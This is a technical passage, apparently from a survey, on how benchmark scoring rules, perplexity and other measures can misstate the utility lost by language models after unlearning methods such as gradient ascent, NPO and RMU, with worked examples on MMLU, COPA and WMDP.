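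One method they tested, task vectors, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted book, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. Besides the usual two terms, their version of GD includes training on mismatched answers. Its retain term keeps predictions on other books close to the original model's. Each cell gives MMLU accuracy and the MT-Bench score.

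| Books forgotten | GA | GD | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2%; 8.2 | 66.2%; 8.2 | 66.2%; 8.2 |
| 1 | 58.2%; 8.2 | 65.4%; 8.0 | 66.2%; 8.2 |
| 4 | 48.5%; 8.0 | 65.8%; 8.0 | 49.8%; 8.1 |
| 5 | 31.0%; 7.6 | 64.0%; 4.9 | 48.9%; 8.2 |
| 8 | 26.7%; 7.7 | 61.1%; 4.4 | 35.2%; 7.9 |
| 10 | 20.0%; 7.4 | 60.8%; 4.5 | 0%; 3.9 |

Under GA, the model loses its MMLU score but keeps most of its MT-Bench score, and the reverse happens under GD, so which method looks better depends on the benchmark. The scores of 20% and 0% are below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters, so they partly reflect how the test extracts the model's answers.

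On Mistral-7B, GA lowered MT-Bench before MMLU, the reverse of the order on Llama. After three books, MT-Bench had fallen from 7.5 to 3.9, while MMLU was 60.5%, almost the same as the original 60.7%. After the fourth book, both scores were 0. Which ability fails first therefore depends on the model as well as the method. GD again preserved MMLU, which was at its original value after six books, but MT-Bench had dropped to 2.7.

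Under GD, MT-Bench scores dropped suddenly on both models at the fifth book, *Pride and Prejudice*. Dou and colleagues tried only one order of books, so unlearning this novel may have been unusually harmful, or five steps may have been too many.

The paper's own method preserved more utility, with Llama scoring 60.2% on MMLU and 8.0 on MT-Bench after unlearning ten books. This method also subtracts weight changes, but only in the weights with the largest gradients on the unwanted book. With NPO, Llama scored 54.8% and 8.0, but NPO did less to stop Mistral from reproducing the books.

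### What goes with collapse?

Retain loss makes the clearest difference in a single round of unlearning. In the Mistral experiment, it raised accuracy after gradient ascent (GA) from 35.6% to 58.3%. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images as well as text. GA scored 0 on six of seven tests, while GD, which adds a retain loss, stayed within 4 points of the original model on all seven.

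But a retain loss doesn't reliably prevent collapse. With GD, perplexity reached 61,550 after the third Harry Potter character was unlearned. In *RA$^2$* (2026), GA and GD both produced degenerate text throughout a test in which models had to write out answers to MMLU-based questions.

Larger forget sets are also associated with greater utility loss. Ji and colleagues tested several methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, which had a utility score of 0.62 before unlearning.

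| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |
| GD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Logit difference | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The number of updates grows with the forget set in this experiment. Ten passes in batches of 32 take about 125 updates for the 10% set but at most 20 for the 1% set, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra text or the extra updates caused the harm. The scores also come from whichever pass gave the best forgetting, so the methods didn't all train for the same number of passes.

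To and Le (2025, *Harry Potter is Still Here!*) used a far larger forget set, 3.1 million tokens of the novels and related discussion. All four models they tested, from OPT-2.7B to Llama-2-13B, collapsed under both GA and NPO. Perplexity was at least 10⁴² and usually infinite. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "infinite" presumably means that the number was too large for the software to represent. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy after NPO was 35.2%, compared with 56.1% in the earlier table, where the forget set had at most about 205,000 tokens. Other settings differed too, but NPO's slower drift evidently doesn't prevent collapse if the run is long enough.

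The effect of **model size** is harder to judge. With the same forget set, GA caused catastrophic utility loss in OPT-2.7B and much milder loss in Llama-2-7B, but the two models differ in architecture and training data as well as size. *PrivUn* (2026) reports severe losses for GPT-2 Large and stable MMLU scores for Llama 3.2 under most methods, and suggests that newer architectures may preserve ability better.

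To and Le conclude that larger models are more stable, based partly on results from task vectors. Task vectors left OPT-2.7B with a perplexity of 1,482 and an accuracy of 36.2%, and Llama-2-7B with 1,867 and 50.9%. Llama-2-13B seems to have lost nothing, but its accuracy and forgetting score both match the original model's to four decimal places. The match could be a copying error, or the method may have barely changed the model.

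Yin and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they used three sizes of Llama 3. Unlearning alone left MMLU accuracy within 2 points of the original in nearly every case. When they added their extra term to suppress the answers further, accuracy fell to between 25.6% and 28.7% for three methods at 1B, but not at 3B or 8B. With a fourth method, JensUn, accuracy collapsed only at the two larger sizes.

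## How does the rule for picking an answer change the score?

Measuring a language model's accuracy requires a rule for converting its output probabilities into answers. Changing this rule can shift the score of an unchanged model by more than 15 points. The rule also determines which kinds of damage the score can show.

Many published scores come from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, ran on it too, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

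### The rules

Let $q$ be the prompt and $o$ an option with $n$ tokens. The option's log-likelihood is

$$S(o \mid q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(o_i \mid q, o_{<i})$$

| Rule | What counts as the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Most probable letter | The letter with the highest $p(\text{letter} \mid q)$, where $q$ lists the options |
| Summed log-likelihood | The option with the highest $S(o \mid q)$ |
| Per-token average | The option with the highest $S(o \mid q)/n$ |
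| Per-character average | The option with the highest $S(o \mid q)$ divided by its number of characters |
| Unconditional normalisation | The option with the highest $S(o \mid q)-S(o)$, where $S(o)$ is its log-likelihood without the question |
| Generated text | Whatever answer a program finds in the text the model writes |
| Exact match | No options; the model is right if it ranks every token of the expected answer first |

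Hendrycks and colleagues used the letter rule for MMLU. Under this rule, each of the four options is a single character, so dividing by length changes nothing. The next four rules score the text of the options, so length matters.

EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains the reasons for each of these four rules. Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens is the simplest, but longer options tend to have lower sums. OpenAI used the per-token average for most tests of GPT-3. It used unconditional normalisation for three, and the only reason it gave was that this improved the results. The harness leaves out the per-token average because two models could give every text the same likelihood and still get different scores if their tokenizers split the options differently.

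By default, the harness reports the sum ("acc") and a length-normalised score ("acc_norm") for every multiple-choice test, according to EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*. To calculate "acc_norm", the current code in EleutherAI's *Metrics* divides by the number of characters, while the older post describes an average per byte. The two counts are the same for plain English but differ for text with accented letters, which take more than one byte each.

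LAMBADA has a single expected continuation and no options to compare. For tests like this, the harness counts the answer as right only if the model would produce it by taking the most probable token at every step. In the violin example, "violin" could have a probability of just 0.04 and still count, as long as no other token had a higher one. If "fiddle" were more probable, the answer would be counted as wrong. If the missing word were a rare name of three tokens, each would have to be the most probable token at its step.

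### A COPA item under four rules

Suppose a COPA item gives the premise "The candle went out" and asks for the cause. The right ending is "Someone had opened the window behind the curtain", and the wrong one is "Someone painted the wall". If each word is one token, the right ending has eight tokens and the wrong one has four. Suppose the model scores the right ending at −2 per token and the wrong one at −3. The unconditional rule also uses the scores without the premise, which in this example are −24 in total for the right ending and −13 for the wrong one.

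Now suppose unlearning adds a cost of 3 to every token, with or without the premise. This multiplies perplexity by about 20.

| Rule | Right ending, before | Wrong ending, before | Right ending, after | Wrong ending, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −16 | **−12** | −40 | **−24** |
| Per-token average | **−2** | −3 | **−5** | −6 |
| Per-character average | **−0.33** | −0.50 | **−0.83** | −1.00 |
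| Unconditional | **+8** | +1 | **+8** | +1 |

The bold figure marks the model's choice. Under the sum rule, the model picks the wrong ending even before the damage, because the right ending has twice as many tokens adding to its loss. The damage widens the gap from 4 to 16. Under the per-token average the gap stays at 1, and under the unconditional rule the added loss cancels out.

In general, lowering every token's log-probability by $c$ changes the difference between two sums by $c$ times the difference in their token counts. Even a small drop can change the answer. If the model had given the right ending an average of −1.4 per token, its sum would have been −11.2 and the choice correct. Any drop above 0.2 per token would then have reversed the choice, and a drop of 0.2 raises perplexity by only 22%. By comparison, the average WikiText perplexity of the 1.3B GPT-Neo model rose by 44% after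 unlearning.

As the loss on each token grows, an ending's length affects its score more than its meaning does. The model eventually picks the ending with the fewest tokens, so its accuracy approaches the share of items where that ending is correct, which may not be 50%. A COPA score that drifts away from chance after heavy unlearning may therefore reflect the lengths of the endings in the test.

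Real damage isn't spread evenly over tokens, so the averages are less stable than in the table. If one token in the right ending fell to a probability of $10^{-30}$, every rule here except the unconditional one would pick the wrong ending. The unconditional rule would too, unless the token was just as unlikely without the premise. Under the per-character average, an added loss per token hurts an option with rare words more than one with common words, because rare words usually break into more tokens for the same number of characters. This doesn't change the choice here because both endings have six characters per token.

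### Does length normalisation fix the problem?

Hugging Face's *Metric List*, which documents another evaluation program, recommends normalising log-likelihood accuracy by length. But *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) finds that this often over-corrects, biasing models towards longer answers.

Averaging log-probability per token can favor a long answer whose later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Suppose the options are "France", which is one token with a log-probability of −2, and "United States of America", whose four tokens have log-probabilities of −4, −0.1, −1.4 and −0.1. "France" is about 37 times as likely, but the per-token average is −2 for "France" and −1.4 for "United States of America", so the longer option wins.

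The same paper proposes a rule called Bayesian accuracy, which combines each option's likelihood with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. The rule needs no extra runs of the model, and it showed less length bias than either the sum or the normalised score across the benchmarks tested.

A rule that over-corrects is less of a problem for measuring unlearning than one whose bias changes with the damage. A bias that is the same before and after unlearning partly cancels when the two scores are compared. The bias of the summed rule can grow with the damage, as in the COPA item, and the change in score then reflects both that bias and the loss of ability the test was supposed to measure.

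### Ties and invalid numbers

A badly damaged model can give several options the same score, or no valid score. The harness's multiple-choice rules don't treat either case specially. The harness passes the scores to the argmax function in Python's NumPy library, which returns the position of the highest value. If several values tie for the highest, argmax returns the position of the first. If any value is NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), it returns the position of the first NaN.

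The next table applies this to a model that considers every token equally likely.

| Rule | Choice of a model with uniform predictions |
|---|---|
| Most probable letter | All tie, so the first option |
| Summed log-likelihood | The option with the fewest tokens |
| Per-token average | All tie, so the first option |
| Per-character average | The option with the most characters per token |
| Unconditional normalisation | All tie at zero, so the first option |
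| Generated text | Random tokens, with almost never a readable answer |
| Exact match | Almost never right |

None of these rules makes such a model guess at random among the options, so Schaeffer and Koyejo's uniform models scored 22.95% on MMLU instead of 25%.

The same can happen to a model that unlearning has ruined. To and Le reported infinite perplexities for several models. If every option's log-likelihood is minus infinity, the options tie under the summed rule, which then picks the first. The unconditional rule subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity, which gives NaN, so it also picks the first option. The resulting accuracy looks ordinary, and nothing in the output shows that the calculation failed.

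If a model produces nothing but NaN and the scoring rule then picks the first answer, the model's accuracy depends on how the test's makers arranged the answers. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) lists a baseline for each test, which appears to be the score for always giving the most common answer, or chance where that is higher. The baseline is 55% for COPA and 100% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A baseline of 100% would mean that the right answer is always in the same position. If that position is the first, the NaN model gets a perfect score.

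### Always the same answer

A model can also give the same answer every time without any ties. Malik and colleagues converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to a ternary model, in which each weight in the main layers can take only three values. They retrained it briefly to adapt it, and it then scored 22.97% on MMLU with the letter rule.

| Model | A | B | C | D | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
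| Original | 2.1% | 20.8% | 18.0% | 59.1% | 44.7% |
| Ternary | 98.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 23.0% |
| Ternary, after fine-tuning | 48.4% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 24.8% | 24.3% |

The ternary model's score is almost exactly the 22.95% that a model would get by answering "A" to every question. This constant-answer score depends only on the answer key.

Even the original model has a strong bias toward "D". It answered "A" on 2.1% of the questions, although "A" is correct for nearly 23% of them, so it got at most about 9% of the questions with the correct answer "A" right. A change that only weakened the bias toward "D" could raise or lower the model's MMLU score without changing its knowledge.

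A constant answer doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely can't express it. To find out, Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right letter from the model's internal activations. It reached 43.8% accuracy with the original model's activations and 26.7% with the ternary model's. So in this case, the model that kept answering "A" had very little usable knowledge left.

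Comparing the length-normalised likelihood of the answer texts instead gave the ternary model 27.3% on MMLU and the original 27.0%, apparently on a smaller sample of questions. The conversion had lowered the score by 22 points under the letter rule. The drop disappeared under the new rule only because the original model also scored close to chance. Switching to a rule that a damaged model handles better therefore helps only if the undamaged model scores well above chance under the same rule.

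Several other tests in their table had the same problem. Both models scored 62.7% on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 69.7% on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), and 65.7% on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). All three scores equal the baseline because the models gave the same answer to every question in each test. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, both scored 36.5%. That is 100% minus the 63.5% baseline, so both models probably gave the less common answer every time. On CB, a small test of logical entailment, the damaged ternary model scored higher than the original, 48.2% to 8.9%.

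To filter out such results, Malik and colleagues accepted a score only if it passed two checks. It had to be at least two standard errors above both chance and the score for always giving the most common answer. The model's balanced accuracy also had to be two standard errors above chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each answer class:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct answers in class } k}{\text{questions in class } k}$$

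With $K$ classes, a model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one class and 0% on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is $1/K$ however uneven the classes are. Ten of the tests passed both checks. COPA didn't; the ternary model scored 57% on it, against a baseline of 55%.

### The same score from different models

*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (Biggs, Soro and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores under the letter rule barely varied between models. The researchers trained 300 small GPT-2-style models on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French, and used another network to generate the weights of further models. They scored 435 of these models on 2,000 MMLU questions, and every score was within five questions of 24.2%.

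Two trained models of the same size, picked at random, disagreed on the most likely next token at about a quarter of the positions in ordinary text. The probabilities they gave to the MMLU letters differed on all 2,000 questions. But the ranking of the four letters by probability hardly ever changed, so the score reflected which letter the models gave the highest probability in general. Biggs and colleagues left MMLU out of their results for this reason.

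On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the models' accuracies were within a few points of chance, so the log-probability of the correct continuation was also measured. For the smallest models, the generated and trained versions differed in accuracy by a negligible 0.01 percentage points on the more typical training mixtures. Their log-probabilities differed by 0.02 per token, which was consistent enough across the mixtures to distinguish from noise.

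Neither of these studies involved unlearning. Rounding the weights damages a model differently than gradient ascent does, and the small GPT-2 models had never learned to answer MMLU questions. The studies therefore don't show how often unlearned models get stuck on one letter. The arithmetic still applies to unlearned models, because always picking a given letter earns the same score whatever caused the model to do it. So does the finding that a model's predictions can change greatly while its MMLU score stays near 23% to 27%. GPT-2 Large went from 23% to 25% on MMLU when gradient ascent destroyed it, and a switch from one favourite letter to another would be enough to explain that.

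### The recurring 57.6% on PubMedQA

The 125M GPT-Neo model's repeated score of 57.6% on PubMedQA is probably a constant-answer score too. The model's scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a set of 500 questions, and 57.6% would be 288 of them. If 288 questions have the same label, a model that always gave that answer would get this score. Jang and colleagues don't report how many questions have each label, so this is a guess, but it is hard to explain otherwise why 14 unlearned models got the same number right.

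The PubMedQA score changed in 11 runs, and in all of them LAMBADA accuracy had fallen below 7%. In the 14 runs where PubMedQA stayed at 57.6%, LAMBADA accuracy was between 17.1% and 45.6%. PubMedQA also fell furthest, to 33.8%, in the run with the lowest LAMBADA accuracy. So the PubMedQA score did change once the damage was severe. But if the model had been giving one answer all along, the fall shows only that it began to give other answers.

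Damage can raise a model's score if it pushes the model toward giving the same answer to every question. On PubMedQA, one constant answer scores 57.6%. The 1.3B model started at 53.8% and, after forgetting 32 passages, scored between 55.4% and 56.8% in four of the five runs. A shift toward that constant answer would produce such a rise.

### Reading the answer from generated text

The letter rule always produces an answer, even from a model that would never write one of the four letters. Scoring generated text is closer to how people use a chatbot. The model writes a reply, and a program searches it for an answer, such as a letter after the words "The answer is". The harness sets no default metric for such tests, so researchers must choose the search pattern and how to compare the extracted answer with the correct one.

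Scores can then fall far below chance. If the program finds no answer, there is nothing to match the correct letter, and under exact matching the question counts as wrong. When a fraction $u$ of the replies is unreadable, the score is

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-u)\times\text{accuracy on the readable replies}$$

A model that guesses among four letters but gives a readable answer only half the time scores 12.5%. One that writes "the the the" scores 0%, which may be why Llama scored 0% on MMLU after unlearning ten books one by one. Unlike a zero under the letter rule, a zero from unreadable output doesn't mean that the model avoids the right answers.

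Undamaged models also fail this way. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small open models whether 885 statements were true and told them to reply with only a letter. The options were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". Six models produced mostly unusable text. Some made a case for every option and never chose one. Another 13 answered "A" nearly every time, although "Yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements.

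The program that reads the replies also makes mistakes. Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 of its decisions by hand. It was right 99% of the time when it found no answer, but only 92% of the time when it found one. ChatGPT was right 66% of the time on the same task.

Comparing the probabilities of the four letters instead eliminated the unusable replies, but 17 of the 26 models then chose "A" almost always and two mostly chose "D". GPT-J's answers were spread more sensibly under this rule than in its written replies, while WizardMath's were spread less sensibly.

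Khatun and Brown also added up the probabilities of the four letters. For 17 models the total was effectively zero, so the letter rule was ranking four letters the model would almost never output, as in the earlier MMLU example. A total near zero suggests that the ranking may be meaningless, but doesn't prove it. Of the 17 models, 15 chose the same letter for almost every statement. The other two, GPT-J and Zephyr, mostly answered "No", which was correct for most of the statements.

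The letter rule already uses the four probabilities, so computing the total only requires adding them. If the total falls from 0.95 to 0.000001 after unlearning while accuracy stays the same, the model has stopped answering in the requested format.

Generated text sometimes shows knowledge that scoring by option letter misses. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions in their own words. They then took the 1,529 correct answers and asked the same models the same questions with four options, making all three wrong options better known than the right one. Scored by letter, the models got only 52% right.

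Abdallah and colleagues attribute this to a preference for famous names. But on the full set of questions, Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% with famous wrong options and 44.9% with randomly drawn ones, so fame may not be the main reason. Either way, choosing the wrong letter is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer, whether unlearning was meant to remove that knowledge or keep it.

### Rotating the options

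To detect a preference for a letter, one can ask each four-option question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always answers "A" then averages exactly 25% instead of 22.95%, regardless of the answer key.

An average of 25% could still come from a constant answer or from random guessing. Counting the questions a model gets right in all four versions gives more information.

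| Invented model | Average over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 25% | 0% |
| Picks a random letter each time | 25% | 0.4% |
| Knows 20% of the answers, otherwise says "A" | 40% | 20% |
| Knows 20% of the answers, otherwise guesses | 40% | 20.3% |

The last column is close to the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, so a drop in it after unlearning is easier to interpret than a drop in the average. Measuring it requires four times as many runs.

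Randomly shuffling the options takes less computation. Khatun and Brown repeated their experiment with a new random order each time. Of the 13 models that had written "A" nearly every time, 11 still chose "A" whatever it stood for, so their earlier answers had not meant "Yes". Only the models based on Mistral-7B gave similar answers regardless of order under both scoring methods. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, shuffled the options for the same reason when they used log-probabilities to measure models' choices in moral dilemmas.

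Rotating the options helps only when the prompt lists them. Under the summed and length-normalised rules, the prompt usually contains only the question and the model scores each answer text separately, so the order matters only in a tie. Rotation also can't detect a preference for some kind of content. A model that always picks the longest option picks the same one in all four versions, and is right in all four when the longest option is correct.

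### Cloze and shortcut-resistant versions of WMDP

These weaknesses particularly affect WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers of unlearning methods use it to check that a model has lost this knowledge, so a low score counts as success. But a model that can no longer answer in letters gets the same 25% as one that has forgotten only the biology.

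*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier detects prompts on a forbidden topic, and the method distorts the numbers that represent those prompts before the model processes them. It tunes the strength of the distortion so that the model's score approaches the one expected of a model that was never trained on the material. For classification tasks, this target may be the score from random guessing. A model that answers every distorted question with "A" would come close to that score, but it would not resemble a model that had never learned the material, which could still interpret the question and make a plausible choice.

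A cloze version of WMDP removes the answer options from the prompt. In a harmless example, the prompt would be "The gas that plants take up for photosynthesis is", and the scorer would compare the likelihoods of "nitrogen", "carbon dioxide", "helium" and "argon" as continuations. A preference for a letter can no longer affect the result, and the model can't work out the answer by comparing the options. But "carbon dioxide" has more tokens than "argon", so the problems with length return. The original model may also do badly in this format, as Qwen did on MMLU, and then forgetting can't lower its score much.

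A shortcut-resistant version keeps the four options but drops questions that a model can get right without knowing the subject, for instance by picking the longest option. Suppose a model has lost all its hazardous knowledge but still scores 40% on an unfiltered test by picking the longest option. Its developers would conclude that unlearning had failed. If further training then stopped the model from using this shortcut, its score would fall to 25%, and the drop would look like a loss of hazardous knowledge that was already gone.

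## What damage does each measure miss?

WMDP covers knowledge that helps attackers, but much of it also helps people who defend computers or study viruses. Unlearning can remove the harmless part along with the rest. MMLU can detect this loss because it scores subjects such as computer security separately, but perplexity on general text mostly can't.

Suppose one token in a thousand of WikiText depends on knowing about computer security, and unlearning makes each of those tokens 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.003, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.03. Splitting the text into pieces differently can change perplexity by a hundred times as much.

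WikiText may also be part of the model's training during unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the retain set for its WMDP experiments. This training protects the predictions that WikiText perplexity measures, but does little for topics that Wikipedia's best articles rarely cover.

The overall MMLU score can miss the loss too. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of removing WMDP knowledge, including RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and the paper's own method, ELM. RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a random vector when it processes text on the forbidden topic. ELM trains the model to continue such text as a novice would. On the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Zephyr, MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.5% with RMU and to 56.6% with ELM.

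A one-point loss on MMLU is about 141 questions. An average subject has 247, so if the whole loss fell on one subject, its score would drop by 57 points. In practice, both methods lowered accuracy only slightly on the subjects closest to the erased topics, and Gandikota and colleagues list this drop as a limitation of ELM. ELM did more harm than RMU to MMLU as a whole but less harm in those subjects, so choosing by the overall score would mean choosing the method that preserves neighbouring knowledge less well.

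### Equal perplexity, unequal abilities

Perplexity can also miss losses far from the forget set. Xu and colleagues had Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and program code in six successive requests, then fine-tuned it briefly on the forgotten text. They measured perplexity on similar text from the retain set. They also tested the model on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and on GSM8K, which has school maths problems that require a written answer.

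| Unlearning method, after fine-tuning | Retain-set perplexity | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| Random labels | 11.4 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| GA | 11.4 | 64.5 | 18.4 |
| GD | 11.5 | 61.3 | 7.3 |
| KL-GA | 11.6 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| NPO | 11.6 | 59.4 | 2.0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 11.6 | 42.9 | 1.6 |

The six models' perplexities are within 0.2 of one another, yet one model kept most of its maths ability and three lost nearly all of it. Comparing these perplexities with the original model's 7.8 shows that something was wrong, but gives almost no indication of how much each model had lost.

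Perplexity can also exaggerate the damage. After 100 requests with NPO at a low learning rate, Yi-6B had a retain-set perplexity of 1,111 but still scored 72.9% on CommonsenseQA and 37.5% on GSM8K. At a learning rate six times higher, perplexity was only 598, but the GSM8K score fell to 1.0%. GPT-Neo 1.3B showed a milder mismatch, with higher perplexity and almost unchanged accuracy. A likely reason for Yi-6B's result is that the retain set resembled the forget set. NPO may have ruined some predictions in abstracts and code while barely affecting predictions in maths problems.

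### Right letters, broken sentences

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sorted the methods into three families. The first, which includes GD and NPO, pushes the model's predictions on the forget text away from the original ones. The second, which includes RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations. The third trains the model to refuse, for example by using DPO to make "I don't know" more likely than the real answer.

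The utility evaluation averaged three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and, separately, two tests that require writing (GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions). NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice averages, but NPO did much worse on the written tests. TAR, a version of RMU designed to resist later tampering, also lost a good deal of writing ability compared with RMU.

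However, "accuracy held" overstates NPO's result, because averaging obscured some of the damage visible on MMLU. NPO scored 46% on MMLU, while RMU scored 60%. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 63.7% in experiments by Gandikota and colleagues. The averages for NPO and RMU can still look similar because a 14-point gap on one of three tests changes the average by less than 5 points.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate the damage, as they did with DPO. Its MMLU score was not clearly better than those of the NPO family, and earlier papers had concluded that it had no advantage in utility. But its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed close to the original model's. The ten-book experiment had the opposite result for GD, which preserved most of Llama's MMLU score but lost much of its MT-Bench score.

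Fan and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote when asked WMDP questions. After unlearning, the NPO and RMU models scored 28% and 27% on WMDP, which is close to chance. On one question, both picked D instead of the correct B. When they had to write the answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", while the RMU model wrote a sentence fragment unrelated to the question.

The logits explain how such different models get the same score. NPO pushed the logits of A, B, C and D close to zero, made them nearly equal, and gave meaningless tokens logits far higher than any in the original model. If we compare only the four letters, the model seems not to know the answer, but over the whole vocabulary it confidently predicts meaningless tokens. RMU kept the letters' logits in roughly their original range but changed their order.

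Fan and colleagues scored written answers with a second model that judges whether a reply implies the correct answer. A low score on WMDP counts as successful forgetting. This method catches a model that picks the wrong letter but can still produce the right answer. It can't distinguish forgetting from breakage, because a broken reply like "@nate@nate" doesn't imply the correct answer either. The NPO family did generally get the best forgetting scores. The prompts included two worked examples to make the models reply with one of the listed options, so this test involves much less free writing than GSM8K.

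### When generated-text perplexity improves

Measuring the perplexity of a model's own output might catch broken writing. Dong and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo 125M, giving it the first 32 tokens of each of 5,000 WikiText-103 samples to continue. They also measured repetition of three-token sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and MAUVE, which is higher when a collection of generated texts is more like human writing. Finally, they tested accuracy on six benchmarks, where guessing would average about 39%.

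| Method and strength | Generated-text perplexity | Repetition | MAUVE | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 50.3 |
| GA, 1 pass | 15.1 | 0.053 | 0.573 | 49.9 |
| GA, 3 passes | 10.5 | 0.163 | 0.119 | 48.9 |
| GA, 5 passes | 3.4 | 0.990 | 0.004 | 40.4 |
| NPO, 1 pass | 26.5 | 0.077 | 0.685 | 51.5 |
| NPO, 2 passes | 17.7 | 0.138 | 0.026 | 42.1 |
| Task vectors, weak | 24.1 | 0.174 | 0.305 | 50.4 |
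| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 32.6 | 0.010 | 0.674 | 50.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 65.6 | 0.005 | 0.450 | 49.9 |
| Flattened predictions, strong | 308.9 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 46.8 |

Perplexity improves with every pass of GA, even as the model's writing gets worse. After five passes, the model answers every prompt shown in the paper with "the the the". Its COPA accuracy is 56%, which random guessing could easily reach on a test of about 100 questions.

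The second NPO row is more deceptive. A perplexity of 17.7 is almost the same as the original model's 17.2, so by this measure nothing happened. MAUVE fell from 0.718 to 0.026. (NPO's COPA figures are identical to its PIQA figures, probably through a copying error, so its average accuracy may be slightly off.)

None of this contradicts the huge perplexities that other studies found after GA, because those studies measured how well the unlearned model predicts text written by people. Scoring the model's own output with another model measures how predictable that output is. Suppose an unlearned model always gives "the" a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other 50,256 tokens. If it writes "the" a hundred times, another model scoring that text might give each of the first ten repetitions a probability of 0.1, before the pattern is clear, and each of the other ninety 0.9.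 The perplexity is then 1.4. But if the broken model scores an ordinary text in which 6% of the tokens are "the", it gives each of the remaining tokens a probability of about one in five million, so its perplexity is about 2 million.

Dong and colleagues don't name the model that scored the text, which matters when comparing their figures with those in other papers. But almost any competent language model can easily predict endless repetition.

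Random text, by contrast, raises generated-text perplexity. The last row comes from a baseline that changes no weights and only flattens the model's predictions as it writes. By the paper's formula, this is equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5. The text hardly repeats, its perplexity is 18 times the original value, and its MAUVE score is low again. So bad writing can have either very low or very high generated-text perplexity. Flattening also lowered COPA accuracy from 63.0% to 53.9%. This can happen when the scorer compares whole sentences, but the test is small, so part of the drop may be noise.

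The results in the table also show that accuracy can miss damage that appears in MAUVE. Weak task vectors left average accuracy unchanged and raised COPA to 68.0%, but MAUVE fell by more than half. Three passes of GA lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but reduced MAUVE by five sixths.

### Reverse perplexity

Gandikota and colleagues tried to make perplexity more informative by measuring it on the forbidden topic, where an unlearned model is most likely to break down. They gave each model WMDP questions and let it write up to 500 tokens without requiring a letter answer. They then used an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B to compute the perplexity of the text, so that the unlearned model didn't score its own output. They call the result reverse perplexity.

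On Zephyr, reverse perplexity revealed damage that the other tests had missed. RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point and the MT-Bench score by 0.1, but it raised reverse perplexity from 6.0 to 24.8. ELM raised it to 10.9. Bad writing about a forbidden topic still counts as damage, because a model that had never read about viruses would answer in normal English, and unlearning was not meant to remove that ability.

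On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the same measure was misleading:

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| RMU | 40.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| RepNoise | 54.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| ELM | 57.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

RepNoise combines gradient ascent with a term that turns the activations on harmful text into noise. RMU lowered MMLU scores by far the most, yet it also got the best reverse perplexity. All three unlearned models had better reverse perplexity than the original, but it is hard to believe that they were more fluent.

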